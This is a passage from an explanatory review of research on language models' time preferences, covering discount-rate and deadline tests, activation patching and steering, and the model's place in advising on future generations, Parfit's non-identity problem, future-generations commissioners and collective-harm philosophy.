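Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience, which fits some cases. When they let Qwen3-4B reason briefly before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available for "immediate needs or opportunities". When the later amount was $85, it had cited inflation, which could not matter that much in seven days. But impatience cannot explain all the missing points for Qwen3-8B, because a $k$ of 0.0016 means it had agreed to wait on most of the same questionnaire items. Under one set of instructions, that model chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

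Letting the models reason did not make their preferences stable. With reasoning, the number of items with a switching point fell from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B and rose from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. In some answers, the written reasoning favored one option but the model picked the other. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play a heroin user choosing between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days, it chose the $47 over $924 but waited for $925, even though it gave nearly identical reasons for taking the money now both times.

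### Choosing a payment that cannot arrive in time

It is hard to call a high or low discount rate a mistake, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a test with a right answer. A model chooses between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most versions state the date by which the choice should pay off. If that date is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so any model that accounts for the deadline should choose it. The researchers varied the deadline, the larger sum, the scenario, the option labels and the order of the options to make 960 prompts, and ran them all on 30 models.

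The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a separate reasoning stage. It chose the payment that could not arrive in time in 47 percent of cases with a one-year deadline, 50 percent with two years and 53 percent with five. The model nearly always took whichever option came first, which produced rates close to those of random guessing. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment again in at most 6 percent of pairs. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

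The original Qwen3-4B failed in a different way, choosing the impossible payment more often as the deadline moved closer to ten years, from 55 percent of the time at one year to 92 percent at five. It seems to have loosely associated longer horizons with longer investments, without checking whether the money would arrive in time.

Leading models did far better. In 95 to 100 percent of cases, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the payment that could arrive. Most of the open models with around four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50 percent. Generalising from small open models to the chatbots most people use will therefore exaggerate this problem.

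Rios-Sialer and colleagues may underrate Claude's score. The Claude models almost never chose the larger payment, which arrives after ten years, when the deadline was under ten years, and almost always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten. The researchers describe this as a fixed cutoff rather than reasoning about the deadline, but a model that reasoned perfectly would show the same jump. The smaller Claude models did become sensitive to the order of the options with deadlines of 20 and 50 years. However, both payments arrive before those deadlines, so this sensitivity does not mean that the models missed a deadline. Moving the larger payment to year seven would help separate the two explanations, since a model with a fixed ten-year cutoff would then wrongly reject it when the deadline was eight years away.

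With no deadline, several models seemed to prefer the long-term payment. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 percent of the time, and the order of the options made little difference for either model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94 percent of the time when it came second but 17 percent when it came first, so its overall rate of 55 percent is not good evidence of moderate patience.

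A model that consistently chooses the larger payment could still have a high discount rate. Waiting ten years for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 at six months earns a return of about 18 percent a year, and waiting for $500,000 earns about 40 percent. A model could choose to wait every time and still discount at 15 percent a year, a rate at which a loss in thirty years counts for less than 2 percent of its size.

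### Where the preference sits inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied the internal workings of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model has 36 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position. To find which components affect a choice, the researchers ran the model on two prompts, copied one component's internal values from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This method, called activation patching, tests whether a component affects the answer, which a correlation alone cannot show.

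One pair of prompts differed only by a sentence that set a time horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months when the sentence was included and $500,000 in ten years when it was not. The researchers then copied the model's internal state from the run with the horizon into the run without it. At layer 20 this hardly affected the choice, but by layer 24 it restored the short-term answer almost completely. The horizon affected the choice through two places in the text, the words that stated it and a point about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) later, where the model wrote its choice.

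Across larger sets of prompts, patching and three other methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35, with attention in layer 24 especially important. A simple classifier applied to layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term orientation in texts with 99.2 percent accuracy. The model's internal states also arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Around the marker that opens the model's reply, this ordering turned into a choice between two options.

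"Localised" overstates the finding, because the region covers more than half of the network. The same region also carries unrelated information, since a classifier could read from layers 19 to 31 how reliable a chain of reasoning was. The contrast with the deadline test is more useful. The model represents time horizons in fine detail but still chooses an option by its position when the deadline is one to five years away. So if monitoring found "thirty years" represented inside a model, that would not show that the thirty-year consequence had affected its advice.

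### What steering changed

To test whether they could change the preference directly, the researchers took the average difference between the model's internal states for long-term and immediate answers and added it back while the model was running:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\hat v.$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at one layer, $\hat v$ is the direction from immediate to long-term answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The push worked best at layers 19 to 22, well before the layer where the classifier identified the preference most accurately. On 20 test prompts, the strongest setting raised the relative odds of the long-term answer about 3.4 times. At a slightly higher strength, the model's writing became incoherent.

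The effect on open-ended answers was smaller and harder to interpret. The researchers asked 13 neutral questions, such as how a team should handle a major organisational challenge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each answer from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). The average score shifted by up to 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 points towards the short term. Answers pushed towards the long term included language about resilience and being "future-ready", while those pushed towards the short term focused on urgency and immediate steps.

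The researchers instructed Claude to look for explicit words about time when scoring, and they did not check its scores against human ratings. Some of the shift may therefore be a change in vocabulary rather than in time preferences. A better test would be whether the steered model warned the Kansas farmer about the aquifer or stopped choosing payments that could not arrive in time.

Further training may be a more precise tool. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. They did not try this with time preferences, but the result suggests that developers could choose a model's discount rate instead of accepting whatever training produces, though they would still have to decide what the rate should be.

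### Why the studies disagree

Improvements in the models may partly explain why GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries gave impatient results while newer models gave patient questionnaire answers. But the methods changed along with the models, and the results for Qwen3-4B show how much the method alone can matter. Qwen3-4B was more patient than people in the questionnaire, less patient in the search for switching points, and showed hardly any recognisable discounting on the surface that Tak and colleagues fitted.

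Whether a model looks more patient than humans also depends on which humans it is compared with and how much money is involved. Even at Goli and Singh's rates of around 200 percent a year, $100 in 100 days is worth about $74, well above the $43 for Kirby's controls. So the models that looked impatient in 2023 would look patient beside the people in Kirby's study. The size of the sums probably explains part of the difference. Mazyaki and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, and Kirby's questionnaire uses sums below $100, while Ross and colleagues used $1,000.

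Kirby's items cover delays of weeks and months, so extending a curve from them to decades is risky. With the most patient fitted value, 0.0016, a loss thirty years away would count for about 5 percent of its size. A constant discount rate of about 10 percent a year would give the same result. That is twice the 5 percent rate that made distant harms nearly vanish in the dispute over climate policy. If the curve held that far, even the models that look most patient in the questionnaire would be short-sighted by the standards of almost every economist Nesje and colleagues surveyed.

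Wording affects the results in less predictable ways. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the two Qwen models answer the questionnaire as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Changing the scenario or asking a model to think first can shift its answer, and the direction of the shift can depend on the model. The order of the options can affect the answer more than anything else, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a deadline.

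Buchanan and Foster help explain why small changes of this kind distort estimates so much. They studied how twelve models chose between investments with different risks. The models ranked options fairly consistently and rejected those that were plainly worse. But moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding an irrelevant third option, could change how strongly a model favoured it. This rarely affected the choice unless the model was close to indifferent. A discount rate is an estimate of where that indifference lies, so a model could choose reliably when one option is much better and still produce a different $k$ every time someone rearranges the question.

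Some results are firm. Leading models in 2026 can respect an explicit deadline, but many small ones cannot. A simple instruction to be future-oriented works on some models and has the opposite effect on others. A single $k$ for a model is much less informative, unless the researcher has shown that it stays about the same when the options are reversed and the wording is changed.

### From patience about money to concern for others

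If a future study did all this and found a model with a low, stable discount rate, there would be some reason to expect that model to give good advice about distant harms too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that cooperation often requires people to give something up now for a shared benefit later. An adviser that treated everything beyond next month as worthless would neglect future harm to other people as well as to its user.

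Patience is not enough, though, because concern for other people is a separate quantity. A simple way to write the weight of a later harm is

$$V=w\,D(t)\,A,$$

where $A$ is the size of the harm, $D(t)$ is the discount for delay, and $w$ is the weight the adviser gives to the person who suffers it, with 1 for its own user. In the money tests the same person receives either payment, so $w$ is the same on both sides and drops out. Take an adviser with the most patient questionnaire result, but which gives strangers a tenth of the weight it gives its user. A stranger's loss of $100 in 100 days counts for about $9. An adviser as impatient as Kirby's human controls, but impartial between people, would count it as $43. Choosing an adviser by its patience about money would pick the wrong one here.

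A high discount rate for money can also be harmless. Someone who can earn 5 percent on savings should take $96 today over $100 in a year, however much they care about their grandchildren. Under the Ramsey rule, the discount rate for money can be well above zero even if later welfare counts in full. A language model has no savings or expenses, so its answer may be a guess at what a typical person would say, a calculation with an assumed interest rate, or a repetition of personal-finance articles, none of which shows how it would weigh a stranger's illness.

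The tests ask a model to choose for itself or for a character, whereas an adviser recommends something to somebody else. Ross and colleagues found that this difference can change the answer, at least for choices about risk. When GPT-4 gave advice, it put less weight on losses for senior citizens than for teenagers and middle-aged people. When it played people of different ages, its attitudes to loss shifted in a different pattern. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the odds of gains accurately but distorted the odds of losses more than people do. The time-preference tests all concern gains, so they may not show how models weigh future losses, such as an aquifer running dry.

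Researchers already use other tests to measure social or environmental concern. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen choice instruments, including separate ones for how a model divides money between people and how it trades off money against the environment. No single instrument can recover all the preferences.

To test how delay combines with the weight a model gives to other people, a researcher could pair the same immediate benefit to a user with four different losses: one to the user now, one to the user in twenty years, one to a neighbour now and one to a neighbour in twenty years. Comparing the user's two losses would show the discount for delay, and comparing the two immediate losses would show the weight on the neighbour. The neighbour's later loss would show whether the model applies both discounts, or discounts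 the loss even more than the two together would predict.

Even that experiment would state the neighbour's loss in the question, but the Kansas farmer's question about cheap irrigation mentions no later loss. A model with a discount rate of zero could still leave the aquifer out of its answer.

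## Future people in policy and planning answers

If the wells run low, the Kansas farmer and the neighbours can complain about the chatbot's advice, and the neighbours can also vote for a limit on pumping. Someone born in 2060 can do neither before the water is gone. People not yet born cannot prompt a model or rate its replies, so a developer who relies on users' feedback will never learn from them that an answer was bad.

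Nobody can ask future people what they want. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues) points out that their precise interests are uncertain and that they will probably disagree among themselves, as people do now. But they will at least need clean air, food and water. Knowing that is enough for an adviser to mention, for example, that a fifty-year water plan would empty the aquifer in forty years.

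### The non-identity problem

A philosophical puzzle seems to offer an excuse for leaving future people out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit observed that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so over time it changes who is born. Parfit asked how many people alive today would have existed if nobody had invented railways or cars.

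Suppose Kansas chooses between limiting pumping and letting the aquifer run down. After a century or two, the people alive under one policy would be entirely different from those who would have lived under the other. Someone born into the dry version might have a harder life, but the limit on pumping would not have given that person an easier one. It would have led to other people being born instead. The argument then runs:

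1. The choice of policy determines which people will exist.
2. If someone's life is worth living, a policy without which they would never have existed has not made them worse off.
3. A policy is bad only if it makes somebody worse off.

It follows that draining the aquifer is not bad for these later people, or bad in any other way on their account. Parfit thought this conclusion plainly wrong and rejected the third premise.

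Parfit compares two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that harms the child and treat those who have it. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those whose children would be at risk to delay conception for two months, until the danger has passed. Each would lead to a thousand healthy births a year in place of a thousand births of children with a disability. The first helps children who would be born anyway, while the second causes different children to be born. Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile. If that is right, an outcome can be worse because the people in it have worse lives, even if it is worse for none of them.

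This reply works well when the same number of people will live either way. It works less well when a policy also changes the size of the population, because the planner then has to compare, say, four million good lives with six million slightly worse ones. Adding up welfare can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided such results but did not find one.

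Other philosophers still focus on individuals but change what counts as harming them. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that an act can harm people by putting them in a bad condition, such as illness or pain, even if they would not otherwise have existed. On this view, a factory that poisons a well harms the child who drinks from it in 2100. This reply is weaker when later people are merely less well off than others would have been. Caspar Hare suggests that an official can owe something to whoever fills a role. For example, a road-safety officer should make things better for accident victims, even though new rules will change who the victims are. David Boonin, by contrast, accepts the argument and concludes that such choices wrong nobody.

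Even Boonin's position gives an adviser little reason to leave out long-term harms. The argument does not apply to anyone already alive or conceived, and those people bear much of the harm from a thirty-year plan. It also applies to benefits as well as harms. A planner who used it to ignore what draining the aquifer would do to people in 2150 would also have to ignore the protection a sea wall would give them, which is most of the reason to build one. Finally, the dispute is about how to judge an outcome. A county planner who sides with Parfit needs to know what the outcome will be, so an adviser who omits it is deciding the dispute for the planner.

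In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) note that what people do now affects who will exist and how many. They hold that several theories of justice between generations can still support protecting future people.

### How to test for unprompted mention

To test whether models leave future people out of their answers, a researcher could start with a request that doesn't mention them but greatly affects them, such as "Draft the cheapest plan for supplying our county with water until 2075." In a second version, the researcher could ask directly how the plan would affect people born after 2050, to check whether a model that ignored them can identify those effects.

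The third request is a control to which future people are irrelevant, such as a request for this summer's lifeguard rota at the county pool. A model that brings up future generations in its answer probably does so regardless of the request.

A version between the neutral request and the direct one is also useful. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a prompt with the question "Who is affected?" and an instruction to look past the central figures to bystanders, background institutions and anyone whose situation "quietly changes". The prompt requires at least five parties but doesn't mention future people. If a model includes them with this prompt but not without it, it can evidently identify them when prompted to consider who is affected. But some models may add future people just to reach five parties, so this version needs a control too.

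The researchers then have to decide what counts as a mention. They could start with *MAVEN* (2026), which sets out a scheme for coding the values expressed in text and images. It defines intergenerational justice as the responsibility of current generations for the future, including avoiding irreversible environmental or fiscal damage. The researchers need a stricter rule. "A sustainable solution" should not count, because it identifies nobody. "Our children" usually refers to people already alive. "Households in the 2070s will have to import water" should count.

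Coders applying the rule should not know which model wrote a reply or which version of the request it answered. Removing the labels isn't enough, because a coder who reads about lifeguards will know that the reply answers the control request. One person could copy out every passage about an affected group, and another could judge those passages without seeing the rest of the reply. The researchers should also decide which requests are material before they see any replies, and limit the length of replies, since a longer one has more room to mention everyone. Even then, coders who respond less strongly to later suffering, as Coleman and DeSteno's participants did, may not notice when a reply leaves out people who would be harmed later.

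The invented numbers below illustrate why the control matters. Each is the percentage of replies that mention future people, from 200 different requests per column.

| Invented model | Neutral request, material stake | "Who is affected?" | Direct question | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | 95% | 55% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| C | 8% | 12% | 95% | 4% |

The three models look equally good on the direct question. A looks best on the neutral request alone, but it mentions future people almost as often when they are irrelevant. The difference between A's two rates is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it could be zero. B's difference is 35 points, with a margin of about 7.

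Suppose half of a county official's requests involve a real stake for future people. When A mentions future people, the chance that the stake is real rises only from 50 percent to 52 percent, so the official will soon learn to skip that part of the answer. When B mentions them, the chance rises to 89 percent. B still misses 60 percent of the requests with a real stake, but asking "Who is affected?" cuts that to 20 percent. That question hardly helps with C, because someone would have to name future people first.

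No published study appears to have run this test on policy or planning answers, or coded such answers for future generations in any other way, so there is no figure yet for how often models leave future generations out of policy recommendations. Some studies come close. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations on Chinese social security by DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and human researchers, and concluded that DeepSeek's were more comprehensive and feasible than GPT-4o's. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examined the positions models take on policies such as the minimum wage when they act as trustees for long-term interests, but that role already directs them to consider the long term.

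### What MORPH-1K adds

The best recent evidence on what models notice in general is more encouraging than the earlier results on scattered details. Kilov and colleagues built MORPH-1K to test whether distractions change which moral features a model identifies. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short scenarios and selected 1,000 from four social domains: personal relationships, work, society and its institutions, and people outside one's own group. They then added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or someone else's chat history to the scenarios. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version.

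Kilov and colleagues measured how similar the lists were in meaning before and after the noise, using a fixed program rather than human or model graders. The program turned the text into vectors (long rows of numbers that represent meaning), and they calculated the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, while lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A far smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored about as low as unrelated lists in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers read this mainly as a change in how finely the model divided up the same content.

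None of the benchmark's four domains is about future people. The nearest theme is environmental stewardship, whose core words include "planet" and "solar". The models were also told to list moral features, so the test does not measure whether they would mention these features unprompted.

Adding scenarios about future people would not be enough to fix this, because the method only compares a model's output on a clean scenario with its output on a noisy version. A model that overlooked future people in both would look stable. The average could also hide it when a model omits them only from the noisy version. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean scenario, one of them about future people, and drops that one when the noise is added. If the other nine match at 0.85 and the missing one finds only a chance match of 0.61, the average falls to about 0.83, still well above the floor. MORPH-1K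 supports the view that irrelevant detail no longer distracts leading models, but it doesn't show whether they would consider someone born in 2060.

### Budgets, charities and stories

A few studies show indirectly where models' priorities come from. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, for a total of 48. On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3 percent in Spain and 14.1 percent in Germany, whereas European governments spend 40 to 45 percent. Housing received about 8.7 percent in Spain, more than four times its real share of roughly 2 percent, and employment received double its real share.

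Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models mirror public debate, in which housing shortages and youth unemployment are more prominent than pension commitments. That is plausible, but the study's design could also explain the result. The prompt for Spain described the housing crisis and youth unemployment, although it also described an ageing population. An equal split among the twelve areas would give each 8.3 percent, close to what housing received. The real shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to about 94 percent, but the models also had to fund education, justice, migration and the environment, so the task itself caused some of the shortfall in pensions.

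The study does not measure concern for future people, and a low figure for pensions is not evidence either way. Pensions go mostly to people alive now, while schools and environmental protection may do more for those who come later. Real budgets are also a poor standard for judging this concern, since governments answer to present voters. If the models follow public debate, future people will get about as much attention in their answers as in the debate. Users' choices may then shift towards the models' answers. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people who talked to a politically biased model moved their budget choices towards its bias.

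Models seem to give much more weight to the long run when asked about charity. In an informal test in May 2026, a forum user asked seven models where they would donate money, running some of them at several reasoning settings. Seven of the ten answers included AI risk or another possible catastrophe, but none ranked it first, and eight put global health at the top. Many answers resembled the advice of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.

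This is weak evidence of concern for future people. A catastrophe would also kill people alive today, so a model could recommend preventing one without giving weight to later generations. The test used one answer per setting, and the wording may have affected the answers. When another user wrote as a parent who had just taken a child to hospital and wanted to help others, Gemini gave no such advice in a couple of tries. One explanation in the discussion was that much of the careful writing about where to give when you have no particular cause in mind comes from effective altruists. A request for a county water plan would draw on different writing, by engineers and accountants, and might not produce the same concern.

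Developers can also change a model's stance with a small amount of training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 short stories. In each story, one character argued either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today, and incidental details such as a sweatshirt linked that character to a university. The characters from elite universities argued for future generations in one set and for people alive today in another. In a control set, the universities were random.

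| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers to open questions | Choice of future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Control: random universities | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

In the charity results, the model's concern for the future rose by more than 55 points after it read about a debate whose future-focused side was linked to elite universities. Comparison with the control showed that nearly all of that rise came from reading about the debate at all, and the link to elite universities added less than 3 points. On the open questions, the link made a difference of about 27 points.

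The control model's results also make it hard to rely on a single measure of concern for the future. The model chose the future-focused charity 69 percent of the time but took a future-focused position in only 27.5 percent of its open answers. If its answers to two direct questions about moral priorities differ this much, neither reliably predicts what it would include in a water plan.

### Offices that speak for future people

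Some governments have tried to solve the same problem by appointing an official to raise it. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, the commissioner played a key role in stopping a £1.4 billion motorway past Newport in 2019, and the first minister confirmed that the law had been instrumental. The commissioner also argued on behalf of people alive at the time, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car and would have gained more from public transport. The office has since addressed AI, for example in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.

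The commissioner's strongest formal tool is a review under section 20 of the law. A public body that receives recommendations must publish a response and explain any it has not followed. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or sue, as Averchenkova and colleagues make clear, although Jones and colleagues list the recommendations as binding. The first commissioner used the power twice, and the office has used it again since, in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) of Project Ynni.

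Other countries have given such offices more power or less:

| Institution | Years | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, parliamentary committee | since 1993 | Research and advice |
| Israel, parliamentary commission | 2001–2006 | Proposing and blocking legislation |
| Hungary, independent commissioner | 2008–2012 | Investigating complaints, going to court |
| Wales, independent commissioner | since 2015 | Reviews that require a public response |

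The offices with the power to block decisions did not last. Hungary's commissioner handled more than 200 substantive cases a year before a new governing party merged the post into a general human rights office and cut its powers and budget. Finland's committee of 17 members of parliament has little formal power, but Jones and colleagues report that it has kept cross-party support and influenced the government's agenda. Four cases are too few to show that power caused the early closures, and Hungary's new government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time.

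A chatbot that mentions future people has less power than any of these offices, because a user can ignore what it says without giving a reason. The Welsh approach suggests a remedy short of giving the chatbot a veto. For any plan covering more than twenty years, a council could require its staff to record what the chatbot or anyone else said about later residents and why the council accepted or rejected it. The duty would fall on the council, which voters can hold to account.

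### Left out because someone objects

All of this assumes that reminding people will help. In *Algorithms in the room*, Mills and Sætra argue that decision-makers leave groups out for two reasons. Some groups are "omitted, but not opposed" because nobody thought of them, and a reminder could bring them in. Others are "opposed, whether omitted or not" because including them would cost money or conflict with what the decision-makers want. Information does little for these groups. For example, a government that has decided to drill on indigenous land already knows the residents' objections.

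Mills and Sætra write about living groups, but the distinction also applies to future people. Hardly anyone opposes future people in the abstract. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in six countries that found more than 75 percent support for institutions to protect them. Opposition appears when protecting them means giving something up, such as a planned motorway or some of this year's pumping. The Kansas farmer may already know that the aquifer is falling but need the income from the corn anyway. A cheaper way to grow crops that need less water might help that farmer a lot more than a warning, which would add nothing.

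A researcher could test whether officials overlook later residents by giving some officials a plan with a paragraph on those residents, giving others the same plan without it, and comparing their decisions. If the paragraph changes many decisions, the officials had overlooked those residents. If it changes none, better prompting of chatbots will not protect later residents, and the remedy has to be a law, a subsidy or different officials.

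Mentioning an opposed group could make things worse. Mills and Sætra warn that officials could use AI-generated perspectives as proof that they had considered everyone, while deciding exactly as before. Their first recommendation is to involve the group itself, which can then object to what others say on its behalf. People who do not exist yet cannot be involved, so nobody can ask them whether an AI represents them accurately.

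People, like AI systems, can be tempted to invent future people who approve of present decisions. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imagined ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks today's readers for their difficult decisions and the clean air that followed. A council could get a chatbot to write a similar letter praising almost any plan. A forecast of the water level in 2060 would be more useful, because hydrologists can challenge it before the council votes.

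## Harms made of many small contributions

A county's water level in 2060 depends on thousands of wells, and one farm's pumping barely changes the forecast. Many requests for advice are about acts like this. One flight does not noticeably warm the planet, one needless prescription rarely makes an antibiotic useless, and one favour to an official does not corrupt a government. It is unclear what an adviser should mention when the act a user asks about makes no noticeable difference by itself.

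In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky examines the argument, open to everyone involved in such cases, that their own act won't make a difference, so they have no reason to avoid it. If they all act on that argument, the harm happens in full. Some philosophers reply that the act does make a difference, or at least might, in which case an adviser can tell the user how large the difference is. Others accept that the act changes nothing and look for another reason against it, such as fairness to the people who hold back. An adviser would then have to talk about what everyone else is doing.

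### Parfit's Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe, and the torturer has obviously done something wrong. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Anyone who thinks unnoticeable effects can't make an act wrong has to conclude that no torturer in the second version does anything wrong.

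Parfit thought that pain could get worse by an amount too small to notice. His argument uses an example about helping people rather than harming them. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and a thousand thirsty men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose the cart already holds a hundred pints.

1. If a man cannot notice a change, it does not make his thirst any less bad.
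2. If each of a series of steps leaves his thirst just as bad, so do all the steps together.
3. The last 900 pints go in one at a time, and no man would notice the effect of any one of them.

It would follow that a man who drinks a whole pint is as badly off as one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so at least one premise must be false, and Parfit rejected the first. People make small mistakes about their own experiences, so they could also be slightly wrong about how bad a pain is.

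On this view, each torturer's thousand tiny additions amount to as much suffering as that torturer used to inflict on one victim. Parfit also offered a less controversial explanation, that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering. He later withdrew this explanation as a mistake in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). One of his reasons was a case in which a torturer's nephew presses the button when either lightning or other torturers have already half switched on the machines. The victims feel the same either way, so Parfit could not see why the difference should matter morally. By the same reasoning, an extra day of pumping takes as much water from the Kansas farmer's neighbours whether drought or other farms lowered the aquifer. An adviser needs to know how much water is left, but not what lowered the level.

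Nefsky points out that the appeal to groups also leaves it unclear why someone whose own act changes nothing should count as a member of the harmful group. Christopher Kutz answers that people share in what a group does when they intend to play a part in a joint project. But drivers aren't jointly trying to warm the planet, and farmers aren't jointly trying to drain an aquifer. They can, however, join a project to prevent the harm. An agreement among neighbouring farms to pump less, like the one in Sheridan County, is therefore worth mentioning even to a farmer who pumps only a tiny share of the water.

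### One purchase in a thousand

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that people misdescribe many of these cases. In his view, many are cases where most acts make no difference and a few make a very large one, but nobody knows in advance which.

Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, sets out the argument with round numbers before criticising it. Suppose a poultry company reviews its sales every month and breeds 1,000 fewer chickens for every 1,000 it fails to sell. If it is 1,437 short, one more lost sale changes nothing. If it is 1,999 short, one more lost sale spares another 1,000 chickens. A shopper who has no idea of the total has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that difference, so the expected effect of not buying one chicken is

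$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 1000=1\ \text{chicken}.$$

The size of the threshold cancels out, so the answer is the same for the crates of 25 in Kagan's example. Anyone who thinks a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it then has a reason not to buy it, even though 999 out of 1,000 purchases would change nothing.

Kagan accepts an exception for shoppers who know their purchase won't trigger a new order. Suppose a shop orders a new crate for every 25 chickens it sells, and a customer knows that exactly 66 other people will buy one that day. The shop will order two crates whether it sells 66 chickens or 67, so this customer's purchase does no harm. The argument therefore depends on shoppers not knowing whether their purchase will trigger an order, and critics reply that they know more than Kagan assumes.

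Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this history can be almost sure that sales won't reach that tipping point. Suppose sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which is slightly more variation than Richard's record suggests. The chance that one purchase triggers the larger print run is then about one in 80 billion. Multiplying by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of less than a ten-millionth of a shirt, whereas Kagan's reasoning would suggest about one.

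Real supply chains have slack too. Shops sell off meat that goes out of date, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford, regardless of small price changes. Nefsky supposes that a poultry producer cuts output only when sales fall 5 percent short. For Tyson, which produced 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013, that would be about 8 million chickens a month. An executive at a large agricultural company told Nefsky that the gluten-free trend had cost it about 5 percent of the market without reducing its wheat production. A company can also respond to weak sales by advertising more or finding new markets. Even giving up chicken for life may not reduce production. Someone who gives up four chickens a month for 60 years buys 2,880 fewer, but a company that reviews sales monthly sees a difference of four.

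Budolfson and Nefsky show that an adviser cannot assume that one more purchase has the average effect. But if a large enough fall in sales cuts production, the effects of the individual purchases must add up to that cut. Purchases far from a tipping point have less than the average effect, so those close to one must have far more. The average is a reasonable estimate only when the adviser knows nothing about where the tipping point is.

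Budolfson extends the objection to electricity, arguing that switching off the lights at home has almost no expected effect on how much power stations produce. This is less convincing because a power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations generally have to produce more when someone uses a lamp.

### Harms without a sharp threshold

Kagan's argument also depends on there being a tipping point, and he insists that there always is one. Suppose a victim feels no pain with a thousand switches off and is in agony with all of them on. If someone asks "Are you in pain?" after each switch is turned on, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change somewhere. Kagan concludes that at least one switch makes a difference the victim can feel.

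Nefsky denies that every case must have a sharp threshold. "Pain" is a vague word, and a borderline victim who is asked whether they are in pain might switch from "no" to "yes" without feeling any change. Similarly, someone naming the colours in a long row of paint samples has to switch from red to orange somewhere, even if every neighbouring pair looks identical. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case, but that nobody may be able to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold need not do any morally significant harm.

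Kagan's reply therefore works only if Parfit is right that unnoticeable differences in pain can matter. Practical advice seldom depends on that claim, because most of the harms at issue can be at least partly measured. A fish stock may have no exact point of collapse, but each extra fish caught can still slightly reduce the stock's ability to recover. Nefsky, too, thinks that most decisions about food involve sharp, though usually unknown, thresholds.

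### What one person's emissions do

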